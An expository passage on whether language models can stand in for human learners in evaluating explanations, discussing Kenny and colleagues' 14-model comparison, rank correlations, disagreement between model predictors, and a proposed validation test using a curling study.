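A language model standing in for human learners can have large errors and still rank two explanations correctly, if the errors are similar for both. In one study that Kenny and colleagues use, people learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit. They scored 63.6 percent after counterfactual explanations, 61.4 percent after causal ones and 59.0 percent after none. A model that scored 20 points higher than people in every condition would preserve this order. If it scored 20 points higher with counterfactual explanations but 23 points higher with causal ones, it would get 83.6 and 84.4 percent, and the order of the two would reverse.

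Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with the results of five studies of people. For the teaching study, they replaced the alcohol problem with invented data because the models probably knew the real formula. Eight of the 14 models put the three explanations in the same order as people did. A random order would match one time in six, so this result is encouraging, although the models are hardly independent of one another.

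Across the five studies and 14 models, the average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Results varied between tasks. Two Claude models matched people's order perfectly for teaching but had a correlation of −0.5 when the task was to improve a classifier. The average excludes a test on biographies, where the models did so well without explanations that explanations could improve their results very little.

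The 0.65 warrants caution for two reasons. The calculation treats each human ranking as exact, but gaps of about 2 points between groups of people might not replicate. And one of the five studies measured whether models, like people, are less willing to follow advice that requires bigger changes, rather than comparing kinds of explanation.

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and people. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor of Llama's answers, it ranked all six kinds of explanation in the same order, but the gain from the quoted sentence fell from 17 points to 4. The two predictors gave identical answers on only 29 percent of questions with that explanation, and nobody knows which is closer to a human reader. In the chess study by Cui and colleagues, the description that helped o3 most was different from the one that helped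 the students most.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common approach called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers check a stand-in against results from people and then use it on new questions. The curling experiment would be a good check for testing explanations of tree search this way. People who read the real justification scored more than a point out of 4 higher than both other groups. That gap is so large that a stand-in could be quite inaccurate and still rank the real justification first.

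A language model suitable as a stand-in for human learners should score about equally low with the shot alone and with the sabotaged justification, and clearly higher with the real one. If it scored 4 in all three conditions, it could already use guards without the lesson. If both justifications helped it equally, the improvement would come from the extra text rather than the lesson. The researcher would need new positions, and probably a disguised version of the sport, because the paper may be in the model's training data. The researcher could use a model that passed to screen 20 new justifications, then test the best two or three on people.
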